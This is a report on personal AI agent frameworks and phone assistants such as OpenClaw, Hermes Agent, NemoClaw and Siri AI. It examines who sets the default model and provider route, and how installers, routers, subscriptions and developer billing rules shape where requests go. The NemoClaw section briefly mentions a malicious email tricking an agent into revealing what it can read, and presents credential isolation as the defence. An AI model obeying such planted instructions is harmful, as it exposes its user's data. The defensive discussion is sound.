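# Who controls the default inference route for personal AI agents, and why it matters

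## How a personal AI agent reaches a model

A personal AI agent is software that uses a language model to act for one person across their messages, files and accounts. Besides answering questions as a chatbot does, it can read an inbox, run a command on a computer or send a message. The model usually runs on a company's servers rather than the person's own machine, so almost everything the agent does begins with a request over the internet. Running the already trained model to answer such a request is called inference.

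The program on the person's side is the agent framework, which engineers also call a harness. It holds the agent's memory, runs its tools and sends the requests. OpenClaw is an open-source framework that anyone can install. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026), from OpenClaw's makers, suggests that a new user might start with an agent that watches their inbox for emails from their children's school and sends a message on Telegram, a chat app, when homework is due or an activity needs preparation. This small job uses nearly every part of the system.

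### One request, step by step

OpenClaw's *Agent loop* gives the order of events as "intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming, persistence". The model plays no part in intake. The Gateway, a process that runs continuously on the user's side, starts a run of the agent when Gmail notifies it of a new email or at a scheduled time (OpenClaw documents both triggers). No model does any work for this parent between runs.

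Next the framework builds the prompt. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that the model has no access to the user's history or the agent's abilities unless the framework includes them in the request. The request therefore contains standing rules, a list of tools with descriptions, the conversation so far and the new email. OpenClaw's *System prompt* lists other files that are normally included on every turn, such as a profile of the user and, where one exists, a long-term memory file. All this is much longer than the email. In a sample session that OpenClaw prints, the system prompt takes up about 9,600 tokens (a token is a fragment of text, here about four characters) and the machine-readable tool descriptions about 8,000 more. A short note from a teacher might add a few hundred.

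The framework then looks up which model to use, attaches a credential that identifies the account to be billed, and sends the package to an address that determines whose server receives it.

The model returns either text or a tool instruction, which is structured output that names a tool and its inputs, such as the Telegram tool and a sentence about Thursday's maths worksheet. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* explains that the response stops with a marker for tool use, the user's software carries out the operation, and the software sends the result back in a further request. The framework can refuse an instruction before acting on it. For a few tools, such as web search and code execution, Anthropic carries out the steps in a separate loop on its own servers instead of leaving them to the user's software.

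In the school example, the framework sends the Telegram message, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again. The loop ends when the model returns text with no further tool instruction. Two requests may be enough for this task. In Rudolph's next example, the user's brother asks by iMessage which iPad the user bought for their father. This would take more requests because the agent has to find the receipt and answer him.

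Each request repeats the earlier conversation, so providers discount text they have recently processed. *Configuring Models*, part of Nous Research's manual for the Hermes Agent framework, puts the discount at roughly 75–90%. Changing the model or account mid-conversation means the provider charges full price for the whole history on the next request.

### Who stands on the path

The inference route is the chain of software and companies that a request passes through between the agent and the model. It may include six parties.

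| Party | What it contributes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Builds the prompt, runs the tools, selects the address and the credential | OpenClaw, Hermes Agent |
| Operating system | Runs the framework and controls its access to files, notifications and the network | Windows, macOS, Android |
| Router | Offers many models through one address and one bill, and forwards each request | OpenRouter, Vercel AI Gateway |
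| Cloud host | Rents out models, often from several developers, on its own infrastructure | Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex |
| Provider | Runs the model and answers the request | Anthropic, for requests sent to it directly |
| Model developer | Trains the model | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |

One company can fill several of these roles. Anthropic is both developer and provider when a request goes straight to its servers. A cloud host is the provider for any model it serves itself. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, so its provider can be any firm with suitable hardware, or the user.

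Engineers also call a router a gateway. AI Engineer's developer guide *Model routing & gateways* uses "gateway" for software that mediates calls to models and "router" for software that chooses where the calls go. Commercial services tend to do both, so this report uses "router" for either.

The table omits Gmail and Telegram because they carry messages into and out of the agent. OpenClaw's *Agent runtimes* calls such services "channels", a separate layer from providers and models. Telegram carries the reminder about the worksheet, but not the 17,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions that helped to produce it.

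The chain can be longer than the table shows. Nous Research runs its own router, Nous Portal, and according to its manual, the Portal serves Claude, Anthropic's model family, through OpenRouter. A request from Hermes Agent can therefore pass through two routers before it reaches whoever is running Claude. Software on the user's computer can also lengthen the chain. When an OpenClaw user signs in with a ChatGPT subscription, OpenClaw usually hands the loop to Codex, OpenAI's agent software. Codex then keeps the primary record of the conversation, and OpenClaw keeps a copy. Codex can also add to the prompt after OpenClaw has passed it on, in which case OpenClaw's settings and logs would not contain the exact text that OpenAI received.

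### Model and route

When people ask which AI an agent uses, they normally mean the model. The route, meaning the service that the agent sends its requests to, is a separate choice because several services often offer the same model. Claude, for example, is available through Anthropic, OpenRouter, and Amazon's Bedrock. Mantis' *Agent runtimes*, the documentation of a research tool hosted at MIT, describes running both Hermes Agent and Anthropic's Claude Code through Bedrock.

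Frameworks record both choices in a configuration file, often in very little space. The sample in OpenClaw's *Configuration* contains this:

```
model: {
  primary: "anthropic/claude-opus-4-6",
  fallbacks: ["minimax/MiniMax-M2.7"],
}
```

And the Hermes Agent manual gives this:

```
model:
  provider: openrouter
  default: anthropic/claude-opus-4.7
```

(Both samples name older models. Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude* now recommends Claude Opus 5.5 for most work.)

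The two files look alike but send the parent's email to different companies. In OpenClaw's format, the first part of the name is the provider, so "anthropic/" means the request goes to Anthropic. In the Hermes file, the line above sets the destination to OpenRouter, and "anthropic/" only identifies the model's developer. OpenClaw can also route requests through OpenRouter by putting the router first, as in "openrouter/qwen/" followed by the name of a model from the Chinese developer Qwen.

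A user can easily choose a model without noticing that an existing setting determines the route. If a Hermes user types a bare name such as "claude-sonnet-4" while OpenRouter is the current provider, the framework looks for the model within OpenRouter and stays on the OpenRouter account. If the user types the same name while on a direct Anthropic account, the request goes to Anthropic.

The route usually affects the quality of answers less than the model does, but it can make a difference even when the model is the same. AI Engineer points out that each endpoint has its own supported features, capacity and credentials, and gives the example of a compatibility layer that Anthropic offers for software written to OpenAI's format. The layer removes any audio from requests before they reach Claude, and ignores a setting that would hold tool instructions to a strict format. The route also determines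 which companies handle the contents of a request and which of them can refuse to serve it.

### Credentials, fallbacks and side jobs

A user can pay for a framework's requests in two main ways. The first is an API key, a long string of characters that the user copies from the provider's website into the framework. The provider then bills by the amount of text processed. The second is subscription sign-in, where the user logs in through a browser and the framework draws on a flat-rate consumer plan such as ChatGPT's. OpenClaw's *Model failover* shows how to combine them. The user lists the subscription first and an API key second. When the subscription reaches its usage limit, the framework switches to the key, and it can return to the subscription once the limit resets. The model and provider stay the same, but the user pays by usage for a few hours.

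A fallback model is one that the framework uses when the first choice fails. OpenClaw retries temporary faults, then tries any other credentials for the same provider, and only then moves down the list of fallbacks. The substitute serves for the current turn, and the next turn starts again from the primary model. In OpenClaw's sample, the primary model comes from Anthropic and the fallback from MiniMax, so an outage at Anthropic would send the school's emails to MiniMax. The default route is therefore best understood as including its fallbacks. If a user has picked a specific model for a conversation and it becomes unavailable, OpenClaw reports the failure instead of substituting another model.

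Auxiliary models do side jobs such as summarising a long conversation so that it fits in the context window, describing an image or giving a chat a title. Each job is a separate request and can go to a different company. OpenClaw's sample sends short internal tasks to a small OpenAI model while Claude does the main work, so OpenAI, Anthropic and MiniMax could each receive part of the same parent's correspondence. Hermes Agent has eleven auxiliary slots, and the model in one of them can decide whether a low-risk command may run without the user's approval. By default, side jobs mostly follow the main setting, so the main model's provider tends to receive those requests too. Hermes tries the main model for all eleven, and skips a job with a warning if that model is unavailable and the user has named no fallback. OpenClaw looks for a small model from the same provider.

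Requests to a local model don't pass through an outside company. The user downloads an open-weight model, runs it with a program such as Ollama or LM Studio, and sets the address in the agent's configuration to their own machine. Google trained the model named in "ollama/gemma4:26b", for example, but requests to a local copy never reach Google. Local models are slower and need capable hardware. OpenClaw waits up to 300 seconds for the next piece of output from a self-hosted model, compared with 120 for one in the cloud. Even when the main model is local, some requests may still go to an outside provider, because the fallback or image model may be hosted there.

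### Who can change the line

The main setting can be even shorter than in the samples above. Docker's *Models*, written for another agent framework, sets both the provider and the model in one line, `model: openai/gpt-5`. A user can edit a line like this in seconds, but a setup program usually writes it during installation, and several features of the software tend to keep it in place.

According to OpenClaw's *Quick rules*, connecting a new provider does not change an existing primary model, and the user must give a further command to switch. Changing the model in a chat also affects only that chat, unless the user asks for a wider change. A parent who tries a different model in one chat and keeps using it there will still have an inbox watcher running on the original default. Defaults seem to matter most for background jobs like this, because nobody is there to choose a model when the job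 starts.

People other than the user can also override the model setting in the file on the user's computer. According to OpenClaw's *Models CLI*, an administrator of a shared installation can restrict which models each role may select. Nous Research lets an organisation pin settings that ordinary users cannot override. A plugin, which is add-on code that may come from a third party, can replace the provider and the model before a run begins. Whatever the file specifies, every party further along the route can also influence what happens to the request once it arrives.

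The default route is the inference route an agent uses if its user changes nothing. For many agents, one line of text sets this route. This report examines who writes that line, who can override it, and what happens if most people leave it unchanged.

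## How agent frameworks and device makers set the default model

Whoever supplies an agent's software usually chooses its default model. Agent frameworks set the default through their set-up programs, while phone makers choose the assistant's model before the owner first switches on the phone. Set-up procedures change quickly (OpenClaw's changed at least twice during 2026), so the dates below matter.

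### OpenClaw fills in a blank

A fresh copy of OpenClaw has no model until someone chooses one. In May 2026, its set-up wizard prompted the user for a credential before a model. The user could sign in with a ChatGPT subscription, paste an API key from one of many providers, connect a router such as Vercel's, point the wizard at a local model, or skip the step. This choice largely settled the route as well as the method of payment. Once the user had picked a provider, the wizard listed only that provider's models, unless that list would have been empty, in which case it showed the full catalogue.

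For OpenAI, the wizard also set the model. After a user signed in to OpenAI or entered an OpenAI key, the wizard wrote `openai/gpt-5.5` if the model setting was empty or already named an OpenAI model. It left the setting unchanged if it named another company's model. A parent who signed in with ChatGPT on a new installation therefore got GPT-5.5 without choosing it, while a parent who already used Claude to monitor the inbox kept Claude. Someone who had deliberately chosen a cheaper OpenAI model would have moved to GPT-5.5 on running the wizard again.

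OpenClaw's wizard automatically wrote settings for three Chinese developers, MiniMax, StepFun and Moonshot, as well as for OpenAI. When a user chose xAI's subscription sign-in, OpenClaw stored the same login for Grok's web search and code execution as well as the main conversation. Users who chose Ollama, which many people know as a program for running models at home, then had to choose between cloud and local, cloud only, or local only. Those who wanted everything to stay on their own machine had to pick local only.

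Once a primary model is set, it tends to stay. As the previous section noted, connecting another provider does not replace it. According to OpenClaw's *Model providers* (July 2026 copy), a provider's plugin may recommend one of its own models during sign-in, but if a primary model already exists, OpenClaw only adds the recommended one to the list of available models. To switch, the user runs `openclaw models set` with the new model's name, or adds `--set-default` to the login command.

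This rule is a sensible protection. Without it, a parent who connected a second provider just to try it could find the inbox watcher sending school emails there. But it also favors whichever provider was set up first. OpenClaw supports more than thirty providers, and for an established user, any other provider becomes the default only if someone runs a command.

The wizard can also steer people by labelling an option. OpenClaw's *Onboarding Wizard Reference*, in a copy from a version released in late February 2026, marked the Anthropic API key as "recommended". By the end of April, OpenClaw's official page listed the same option without the word, and in May no provider was labelled as recommended over its rivals. OpenClaw's founder had joined OpenAI in mid-February, but the timing is weak evidence of a connection, since the label was still there at least some days after the move and OpenAI's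 option did not receive it later.

### What the installer finds on the computer

Version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, changed where the default comes from. Rudolph explains that first-time installation now starts from what is already on the computer, including ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, API keys and local models. TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app* (2026) has more detail. The installer scans for logins to Codex, ChatGPT or Claude, for API keys, and for models in Ollama or LM Studio. Before saving the chosen model, it confirms that the model can answer a request. (OpenClaw has released further versions since. The headline changes in OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) concern skills, apps and backups, not the choice of model.)

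This is easier for the user. Someone who already pays for ChatGPT doesn't have to open an account elsewhere, enter a card number, and copy a long key into a file. It is also a defensible guess at what the user wants, since they have already chosen that company.

Detection nevertheless favours incumbents, because it can find only providers already set up on the computer. In an invented example, 100 people install OpenClaw, of whom 60 have a ChatGPT login, 20 have a Claude login and 20 have no login. If everyone accepts what the installer finds, 80 of the 100 defaults go to OpenAI or Anthropic. A better or cheaper newcomer can compete only for the remaining 20, unless it persuades people to switch afterwards. Companies' shares of the chatbot market therefore carry over into the agent market, even though people may want different things from the two. Someone who chose ChatGPT for help with recipes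 may never have considered whether OpenAI should receive their family's correspondence.

Price also favors a provider the user already subscribes to. The subscriber has paid the monthly fee, so using the agent within the plan's limits feels free, whereas a new provider would normally charge for every token. This difference matters because each request includes thousands of tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. The size of the advantage depends on whether the provider lets outside frameworks use its subscriptions, and providers differ on this. If a provider refuses to serve a subscriber's login, that login should fail the installer's test request.

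The installer must also be able to recognise the existing login. This helps OpenAI and Anthropic, because people install Codex and Claude Code on their own computers and sign in to them. When a company's customers use only its website, there is much less on their computers for an installer to find.

Local models may also gain from version 2.0. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent and connect it to a private OpenAI-compatible endpoint*, a guide to running OpenClaw on one's own hardware, describes the older kind of procedure. The user selects "Skip for now" when asked about providers, starts a model server separately, gives it a context window of at least 32,000 tokens, and configures OpenClaw to use its address before starting the agent. Users who chose a cloud option when asked about providers did not have to take these extra steps.

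An installer that detects Ollama removes much of this extra work for people who already have a local model. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Improves User Onboarding* (2026), an AI-written summary of an OpenClaw announcement, describes a further step in September. On Windows computers with an NVIDIA RTX graphics card and at least 24GB of memory, OpenClaw suggests a suitable local model and helps to set it up, which gives users a route they did not have before. The required hardware is expensive, which limits how many people this can help. NVIDIA presumably benefits, since the suggestion makes its larger cards more useful.

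### Who runs OpenClaw

A few lines in an installer can direct many requests, so it matters who can change those lines. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw (Mijares Torres, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenClaw would continue in a foundation as an open-source project that OpenAI would keep supporting.

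The project moved to that foundation in July, according to TechSpot. The foundation is an American non-profit that aims, according to OpenClaw's announcement, to be "the Switzerland of AI", neutral ground for every model and laboratory. The University of Michigan is its largest donor. OpenAI, another major donor, also supports the project's inference and has set up an internal team, Claw Labs, to work on shared product improvements. Steinberger leads that team. NVIDIA, Microsoft, Red Hat and Tencent are among the foundation's partners. Tencent has added full-time maintainers, and Red Hat's team includes a core maintainer.

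The announcement says that "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones." He therefore has the most influence over the default in a supposedly neutral framework. He also works for one of the companies competing to be that default, which is a conflict of interest whether or not it has affected anything.

So far, the documented behaviour gives only weak grounds for suspecting that OpenAI favours its own models. The May wizard wrote an OpenAI model after an OpenAI sign-in, but it did something similar for MiniMax. The rule against replacing an existing default works against OpenAI whenever a Claude user connects a ChatGPT account. Version 2.0 also looks for Claude logins and local models, not only ChatGPT logins. If OpenAI wanted to use its position, it would more likely do so in small ways, such as through the order in which the installer lists what it has found on a computer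 with both a ChatGPT and a Claude login.

OpenClaw's MIT licence provides some protection, because it lets anyone copy the code, change the default and distribute the result. This restrains the foundation somewhat, since contributors who thought it had sold out could leave and develop their own version. It protects ordinary users less, because they install the best-known version and would probably never hear about a dispute over the order of a menu.

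### Hermes Agent recommends its maker's own router

TechSpot reports that Reddit users now regularly recommend Hermes Agent to newcomers instead. Its maker, Nous Research, has a more direct interest in the default than OpenClaw's foundation does, because it sells access to models through Nous Portal, a paid router. Rudolph stresses that OpenClaw is not selling anything.

Nous Research's *LLM and Model Providers*, in a copy from late October 2026, recommends running Hermes through the Portal, a subscription that covers more than 300 models, including Claude, GPT and Gemini. A new user can run one command, `hermes setup --portal`, to log in, set Nous as the provider, and switch on the Tool Gateway, which handles web search, image generation, speech and browser automation through the same subscription.

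The Portal is recommended but optional. The same manual lists more than forty ways to connect to a model, including direct accounts with the big developers, rival routers such as OpenRouter, and any custom address the user enters. Users can also run a local model.

The recommended option requires the least work, and much of the manual's case for it rests on how confusing the alternatives are. A table lists what various consumer subscriptions cover when used with Hermes, along with common surprises. Some plans can't be used at all, and others require extra credits on top of the monthly fee. An offer of "One subscription instead of five" appears directly below these details. The confusion is real and other companies caused most of it, but Nous Research earns money from people who want to avoid it.

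A single set-up command also sends the Portal more than the main conversation. The Portal also receives the side jobs, which follow the main model by default, and the searches and browser sessions that go through the Tool Gateway. (Requests to the Portal carry a tag that identifies them as coming from Hermes.)

Switching away from the Portal is a little harder than signing up. Within a chat, the `/model` command switches only between providers the user has already set up. To add a new one, the user has to leave the session, run `hermes model` in the terminal, sign in or enter a key, and start again. Side jobs then switch to the new main model too, but anyone who cancels the Portal subscription will also have to replace web search and the other services it provided.

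The maker of a framework can influence the route by changing which providers are built in, as well as which one it recommends. By October, Nous Research had moved GitHub's Copilot from the providers built into Hermes to a separate plugin, which it built but does not support. People who already used Copilot with Hermes get the plugin automatically, but new users have to know that it exists and install it. As in OpenClaw, existing users keep their route, and the maker's choices mainly affect people setting up for the first time.

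### NemoClaw puts NVIDIA in the line

OpenClaw's open licence also lets other companies package the framework with their own default model. NVIDIA did this with NemoClaw. One command installs OpenClaw, NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron models, and OpenShell, a layer that restricts what the agent can access. Siegler (2026), in *Can Someone Finally Architect Personal Assistant AI?*, describes NemoClaw as an attempt to deal with OpenClaw's obvious security problems.

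NemoClaw runs the agent on the user's hardware, but by default it sends the agent's requests to an NVIDIA model in NVIDIA's cloud, so the contents of any file the agent reads go to NVIDIA. The Nemotron models can also run on the user's hardware. The OpenClaw foundation presents NemoClaw as a way to run a private agent on one's own hardware, which can mislead people about where the agent's requests go by default.

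An ordinary OpenClaw installation stores the inference credential among the agent's own files, by default in plain text. NemoClaw instead keeps it in a gateway between the agent and the outside world, which attaches it to outgoing requests. This protects the credential even if a malicious email tricks the agent into revealing everything it can read. But the gateway also decides where inference goes, so a user who edits only the agent's model setting may not have changed the route, which has to be changed at the gateway.

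Microsoft's Scout agents for businesses also use OpenClaw's open-source code, with Microsoft's own security and controls, so Microsoft can set the default for its customers. A count of all "OpenClaw users" would therefore reveal very little about where their requests go.

### Apple's Siri uses Google's technology

Apple announced a rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, on 8 June 2026. It counts as a personal AI agent because it can search a user's messages, emails and photos, use what is on the screen, and take actions across apps. According to Apple (2026), it runs on the company's own Apple Foundation Models, partly on the device and partly on servers through Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for requests the phone can't handle alone.

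The announcement does not mention Google, but five months earlier Apple and Google had issued a joint statement (Google, 2026) announcing a multi-year agreement under which Apple's next generation of models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". Apple had concluded that Google's technology offered the most capable foundation.

Apple and Google did not publish the price of their Gemini deal. *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* collects press reports of the terms. Bloomberg put the payment at $1 billion a year, and the Financial Times described the deal as a cloud-computing contract, not a licence. The Information reported that Apple would fine-tune the models (train them further for its own purposes) and control the interfaces people use to access them.

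Accounts differ on whether Siri is "really" Gemini. The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* describes Siri AI as running on a custom Gemini model of about 1.2 trillion parameters. iDrop News' *Siri Isn't Gemini* objects that Apple controls all the pieces, and lists five Apple models. Two run on the device, with 3 billion and 20 billion parameters, and the larger needs 12GB of memory. Three run on servers, including a "Pro" model for agentic tools and harder reasoning. Both accounts can be mostly right, because a company can adapt another's model, rename it and run it under its own rules.

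The main questions about an inference route are who operates the model and who could see the request. Apple makes the device, the operating system, the agent software and the final models. Google supplies the underlying technology and some of the computers. *Apple Intelligence in appleOS 27* (2026) notes that Private Cloud Compute also runs on Google Cloud. Apple states that the system neither stores personal data nor makes it accessible to Apple or anyone else, and that outside experts can verify this. If that holds on Google's machines too, Google gets paid for Siri's requests without being able to read them, which is unusual and much better for privacy than the ordinary route to a provider.

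Users can change very little about which model Siri uses. Apple has offered ChatGPT inside Siri as an optional extension. According to a May 2026 copy of Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, which predates the rebuilt Siri, the extension is off by default and no information goes to OpenAI until the user enables it. 9to5Mac's *Siri AI app on iOS 27 lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* describes a pre-release version of the new app, which opened with Siri AI selected. Users could long-press the text field and choose ChatGPT from a menu, but no other chatbot was available.

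A few days before Apple announced Siri AI, MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026) reported that any AI company would be able to connect its service through a feature called Extensions, and that users would choose the one they preferred. Apple's announcement does not mention Extensions. Even if Extensions works as reported, it would let people use another company's chatbot but not replace the model Siri uses to search their messages and act in their apps.

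On iPhones, Siri AI requires a 15 Pro or newer, and Apple is not offering it in China for now. In the European Union it is available on Macs but not on iPhones or iPads, because Apple and the European Commission disagree about how much access rival assistants must get. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) gives the company's side of the dispute. Where Siri AI is available, being the default gives it very wide reach. In *The AI Assistant Wars*, Siegler (2026) judged in October that Siri AI was weaker than the best rival assistants but had a natural advantage because Apple preinstalls it.

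### Google pays for a place on Samsung's phones

Google makes Android, the Gemini app and the Gemini models, so it can put its own model behind its assistant without a contract. Users can replace the whole assistant by selecting another company's app in Android's settings, and the shortcut that normally opens Gemini then opens that app. Someone who keeps the Gemini app can choose between Google's models but can't have it send requests to Claude. Google controls how much of the phone a replacement assistant can access, an issue European regulators have taken up. Google's more autonomous agent, Gemini Spark, was still in beta in October 2026, according to Siegler.

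Samsung makes its phones but not their operating system or Gemini, and the default assistant on them rests on a contract with Google. Google executive Peter Fitzgerald testified in April 2025, in the US government's search antitrust case, that Google had begun paying Samsung that January to preinstall Gemini. Google paid a fixed monthly amount for each device plus a share of Gemini's advertising revenue. The agreement was to last at least two years, so on its original terms it would still have been running in late 2026, but the court has since restricted Google's agreements of this kind. Since the Galaxy S25, released in early 2025, holding down the side button on Samsung's flagship phones has opened Gemini by default. The owner can assign the button to Samsung's own assistant, Bixby, or to another assistant app.

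The payments in the two deals run in opposite directions. Apple reportedly pays Google for technology to use in a product that carries Apple's name, while Google pays Samsung to offer Samsung's customers a product that carries Google's. The Samsung deal closely resembles those in web search, where Google has long paid phone makers and browser companies, including Apple, to be the default. Samsung's contract gives it a reason to keep Gemini in place, whereas Apple's gives it a reason to drop Google as soon as its own technology is good enough. Most Siri users would probably not notice the change.

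### Settings that users can edit and settings they can't

All of these products have a default model, but only some let the user change it. In OpenClaw or Hermes, a user can change the model, the provider or both, and keep the agent's memory, tools and messaging accounts. Siri AI has no such setting, though users can instead turn the assistant off, ask ChatGPT a particular question, or use another app.

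A user who switches to another app gives up more than one who changes the model by editing a line. Siri can read messages across the phone and act inside other apps, and a rival generally can't do all of that, so a user who objects only to Google's involvement has to give up those abilities too. Users also have no say when the maker changes the model, as when Apple moved Siri to Gemini-based technology through a software update. Under OpenClaw's rules, by contrast, one company's model can replace another's as the primary only after a command from the user.

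Assistants from model developers are closer to Siri in this respect. OpenAI has built its assistant, Dots, into ChatGPT, and Meta's Muse was still the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store a month after its launch, as Siegler reports. People who choose these products are also choosing the model developer, so the default is less surprising, but they usually have no configuration line to edit if they want to change it later.

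There is a reasonable case for a fixed route, because it leaves less for users to get wrong and no plugin can quietly redirect their requests. Apple can promise a certain level of privacy for Siri because it controls the whole path, whereas OpenClaw can't promise anything about whichever of thirty providers the user selects. For the parent with the school emails, Apple's fixed choice may well be safer than an editable one they don't understand. But its safety depends on Apple, and the parent would have little recourse if Apple changed it for the worse.

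An editable setting can also be hard for some users to change. Changing OpenClaw's primary model takes one command, but users have to know that there is a primary model and be comfortable typing commands. Version 2.0 moved most configuration out of the initial set-up so that people could get to a first conversation faster. This is good design, but it also means that more people will start using an agent without having seen the setting that determines where their requests go.

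The table compares the products as of late 2026, using the most recent set-up described above for each.

| Product | Who writes the default | Who profits from it | Steps needed to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | The installer, starting from logins, keys and local models already on the computer | Mostly the provider that the user already has an account with; OpenClaw sells no inference | Connect another provider, then run one command or edit one line |
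| Hermes Agent | The user at set-up; the recommended one-command set-up selects Nous Portal | Nous Research, through subscriptions, and the companies that serve the Portal's models | Leave the chat, run `hermes model`, then sign in to another provider; replace the Portal's tools separately if cancelling |
| NemoClaw | NVIDIA | NVIDIA, as provider and as a seller of hardware | Change the provider and credential at the gateway, outside the agent |
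| Siri AI | Apple | Apple, and Google through a reported $1 billion a year | No setting for Siri's own model; ChatGPT is available as an optional extra |
| Gemini on Android | Google | Google | Select another assistant app in the settings; Gemini itself runs only on Google's models |
| Gemini on Samsung phones | Samsung, under a contract with Google | Google, and Samsung through payments from Google | Assign the side button to another assistant app |

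## How model developers decide which routes are open

A default route works only while the model's developer agrees to serve it. OpenClaw can set Claude as the default in its configuration file, and the user can leave it there for years, but Anthropic can make that route more expensive, forbid certain companies from offering it, or stop supplying a particular customer. OpenAI has the same powers over GPT. Both companies used these powers in 2026, and each later reversed one of its decisions.

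### Which subscriptions pay for an outside agent

On 4 April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting Claude subscribers run OpenClaw on their subscriptions at no extra charge. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* quotes the email telling customers that they could no longer use their "subscription limits for third-party harnesses including OpenClaw". Anthropic planned to extend the rule to every other outside framework within weeks, according to The Next Web (2026).

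Claude still worked in OpenClaw, but at a different price. Users could enter an API key or turn on "extra usage", which adds pay-as-you-go billing to a subscription account. Anthropic now appears to call this "usage credits", and says they let subscribers who have used up their plan's five-hour or weekly allowance continue at standard API rates. Unlike people chatting with Claude, OpenClaw users in April were charged from the first token, not just after using up that allowance. To soften the change, Anthropic offered a one-off credit worth a month's subscription. Subscribers had until 17 April to claim it and could spend it in third-party products, according to Anthropic's help page.

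The Next Web reported that some users' costs would rise by up to 50 times. That would be $1,000 a month for someone on a $20 plan, so the figure presumably describes the heaviest users.

Anthropic then changed course twice. In May it announced that paid plans would cover outside tools again, but from a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Zed, which makes a code editor, told its users that from 15 June the credit would be $20 on the Pro plan and $100 or $200 on the two sizes of Max, with standard API rates after that. On 15 June, Anthropic paused the change. Anthropic states in *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) that third-party apps "still draw from your subscription limits". A Claude plan therefore covers outside agents again, although Anthropic describes this as the position "for now".

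The word "still" seems inconsistent with the April email, and the whole statement seems inconsistent with another of Anthropic's rules. Under Anthropic's *Legal and compliance*, outside developers may not put a Claude login into their own applications or route requests through their users' plan credentials. They should use API keys, and Anthropic may enforce this without notice. The two positions can be partly reconciled. A framework can start the user's own unmodified copy of Claude Code, which the user has signed in to on Anthropic's own page, and give it a task through the `claude -p` command without ever touching the login. But "third-party app usage" seems to cover more than that, and Anthropic doesn't say where the boundary is. A parent who runs the inbox watcher on a Claude plan is probably relying more on Anthropic's tolerance than on any firm right.

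OpenAI has been more open to outside tools. Its *Service terms* (2026) describe "Sign in with ChatGPT", which developers can use to let people connect their ChatGPT accounts, including some account features, to an outside tool. OpenClaw usually has Codex run the agent loop for ChatGPT subscribers, so this openness also puts more of OpenAI's software on the inference route. When Anthropic announced its separate meter in May, Sam Altman offered new business customers two months of free Codex. Axios added the caveat "at least for now", since OpenAI faces the same costs. OpenClaw also offers a sign-in for xAI's subscriptions.

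These billing rules can change the default without any change to OpenClaw's code. If Anthropic again refused plan logins from outside frameworks, those logins would fail the OpenClaw installer's test, and new users with only a Claude subscription would have to start with something else.

### What a month costs

Suppose the school agent runs 50 times a day, roughly every half-hour, and makes three requests each time. That comes to 4,500 requests in a 30-day month. Each request includes the 17,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions from OpenClaw's sample session, plus about 2,400 tokens of email and conversation, and the model writes 300 tokens in reply.

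Prices differ between models, so this example assumes round prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, with 90% off input that the provider has processed in the last few minutes. For simplicity, it also assumes that the provider charges full price for the first request in each run and discounts all the input in the other two.

| | Tokens per month | Assumed price per million | Cost |
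|---|---|---|---|
| Input, first request of each run | 30 million | $5.00 | $150 |
| Input, later requests | 60 million | $0.50 | $30 |
| Output | 1.35 million | $25.00 | $34 |
| Total by API key | | | $214 |

A subscription has a fixed monthly price as long as the agent stays within the plan's limits. A $100 plan would save the user $114 a month compared with paying by API key, but the saving depends on heavy use and an expensive model. A run costs about 14 cents by API key, so the plan is cheaper only above 23 runs a day. At a fifth of these token prices, the API bill would be $43, less than the price of the plan.

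Users can't easily tell in advance whether an agent will stay within a subscription plan's usage limit. Anthropic describes its Max plan as allowing five times Pro's usage, but users can't work out a number of tokens from that. Any usage over the limit must either wait for the next reset or be paid for with usage credits at API rates.

Since October, Anthropic has also offered a middle option, in which a subscription includes monthly API credits. The Max plan includes $100 a month and the Ultra plan $200, according to Anthropic's plan table. Subscribers spend the credits through an API key from the developer account linked to their plan. In the example, the Max plan's $100 would run out after 14 days, and the rest of the month would cost $114 on top of the subscription.

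### Does cost explain the restrictions?

The arithmetic makes Anthropic's stated reason plausible. The company argued in April that its own tools were built to reuse recently processed text, while outside frameworks often failed to. If the school agent got no discount at all, its bill at API rates would be $484 instead of $214. (API rates are prices, so neither figure shows what Anthropic pays to serve the agent, or whether it loses money.)

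Agents also use models far more than people do. According to Axios, a person might send dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can make thousands of requests. By May, ServiceNow and Uber had spent their AI token budgets for the year, and Anthropic was struggling to find enough computing power.

The plans already had limits, and a subscriber who used up the week's allowance had to stop, whichever program had used it. People usually argue that these limits weren't enough because a flat price relies on most subscribers leaving much of their allowance unused, and an agent that works through the night leaves little unused. Anthropic states that the advertised limits on Pro and Max assume "ordinary, individual usage".

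The design of the May plan is better evidence for the cost explanation than anything Anthropic said about it. As Zed described it, the separate meter would have covered rival tools and also `claude -p`, a command in Anthropic's own Claude Code, so the plan mostly separated automated use from use by people. The April rule fits the cost explanation less well, because a heavy Claude Code user kept the flat rate while a light OpenClaw user paid for every token.

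### OpenAI's approval rule for intermediaries

Price rules affect people who have their own account with the developer. Many agents instead reach a model through a router's account, and OpenAI has required routers to get permission since 20 November 2026.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) require anyone who operates "a model-access intermediary platform", or another service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, to get OpenAI's review and approval first. An application doesn't need approval merely because it uses a model to power its features. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement covered model routers and AI gateways, and that approved partners must meet safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations.

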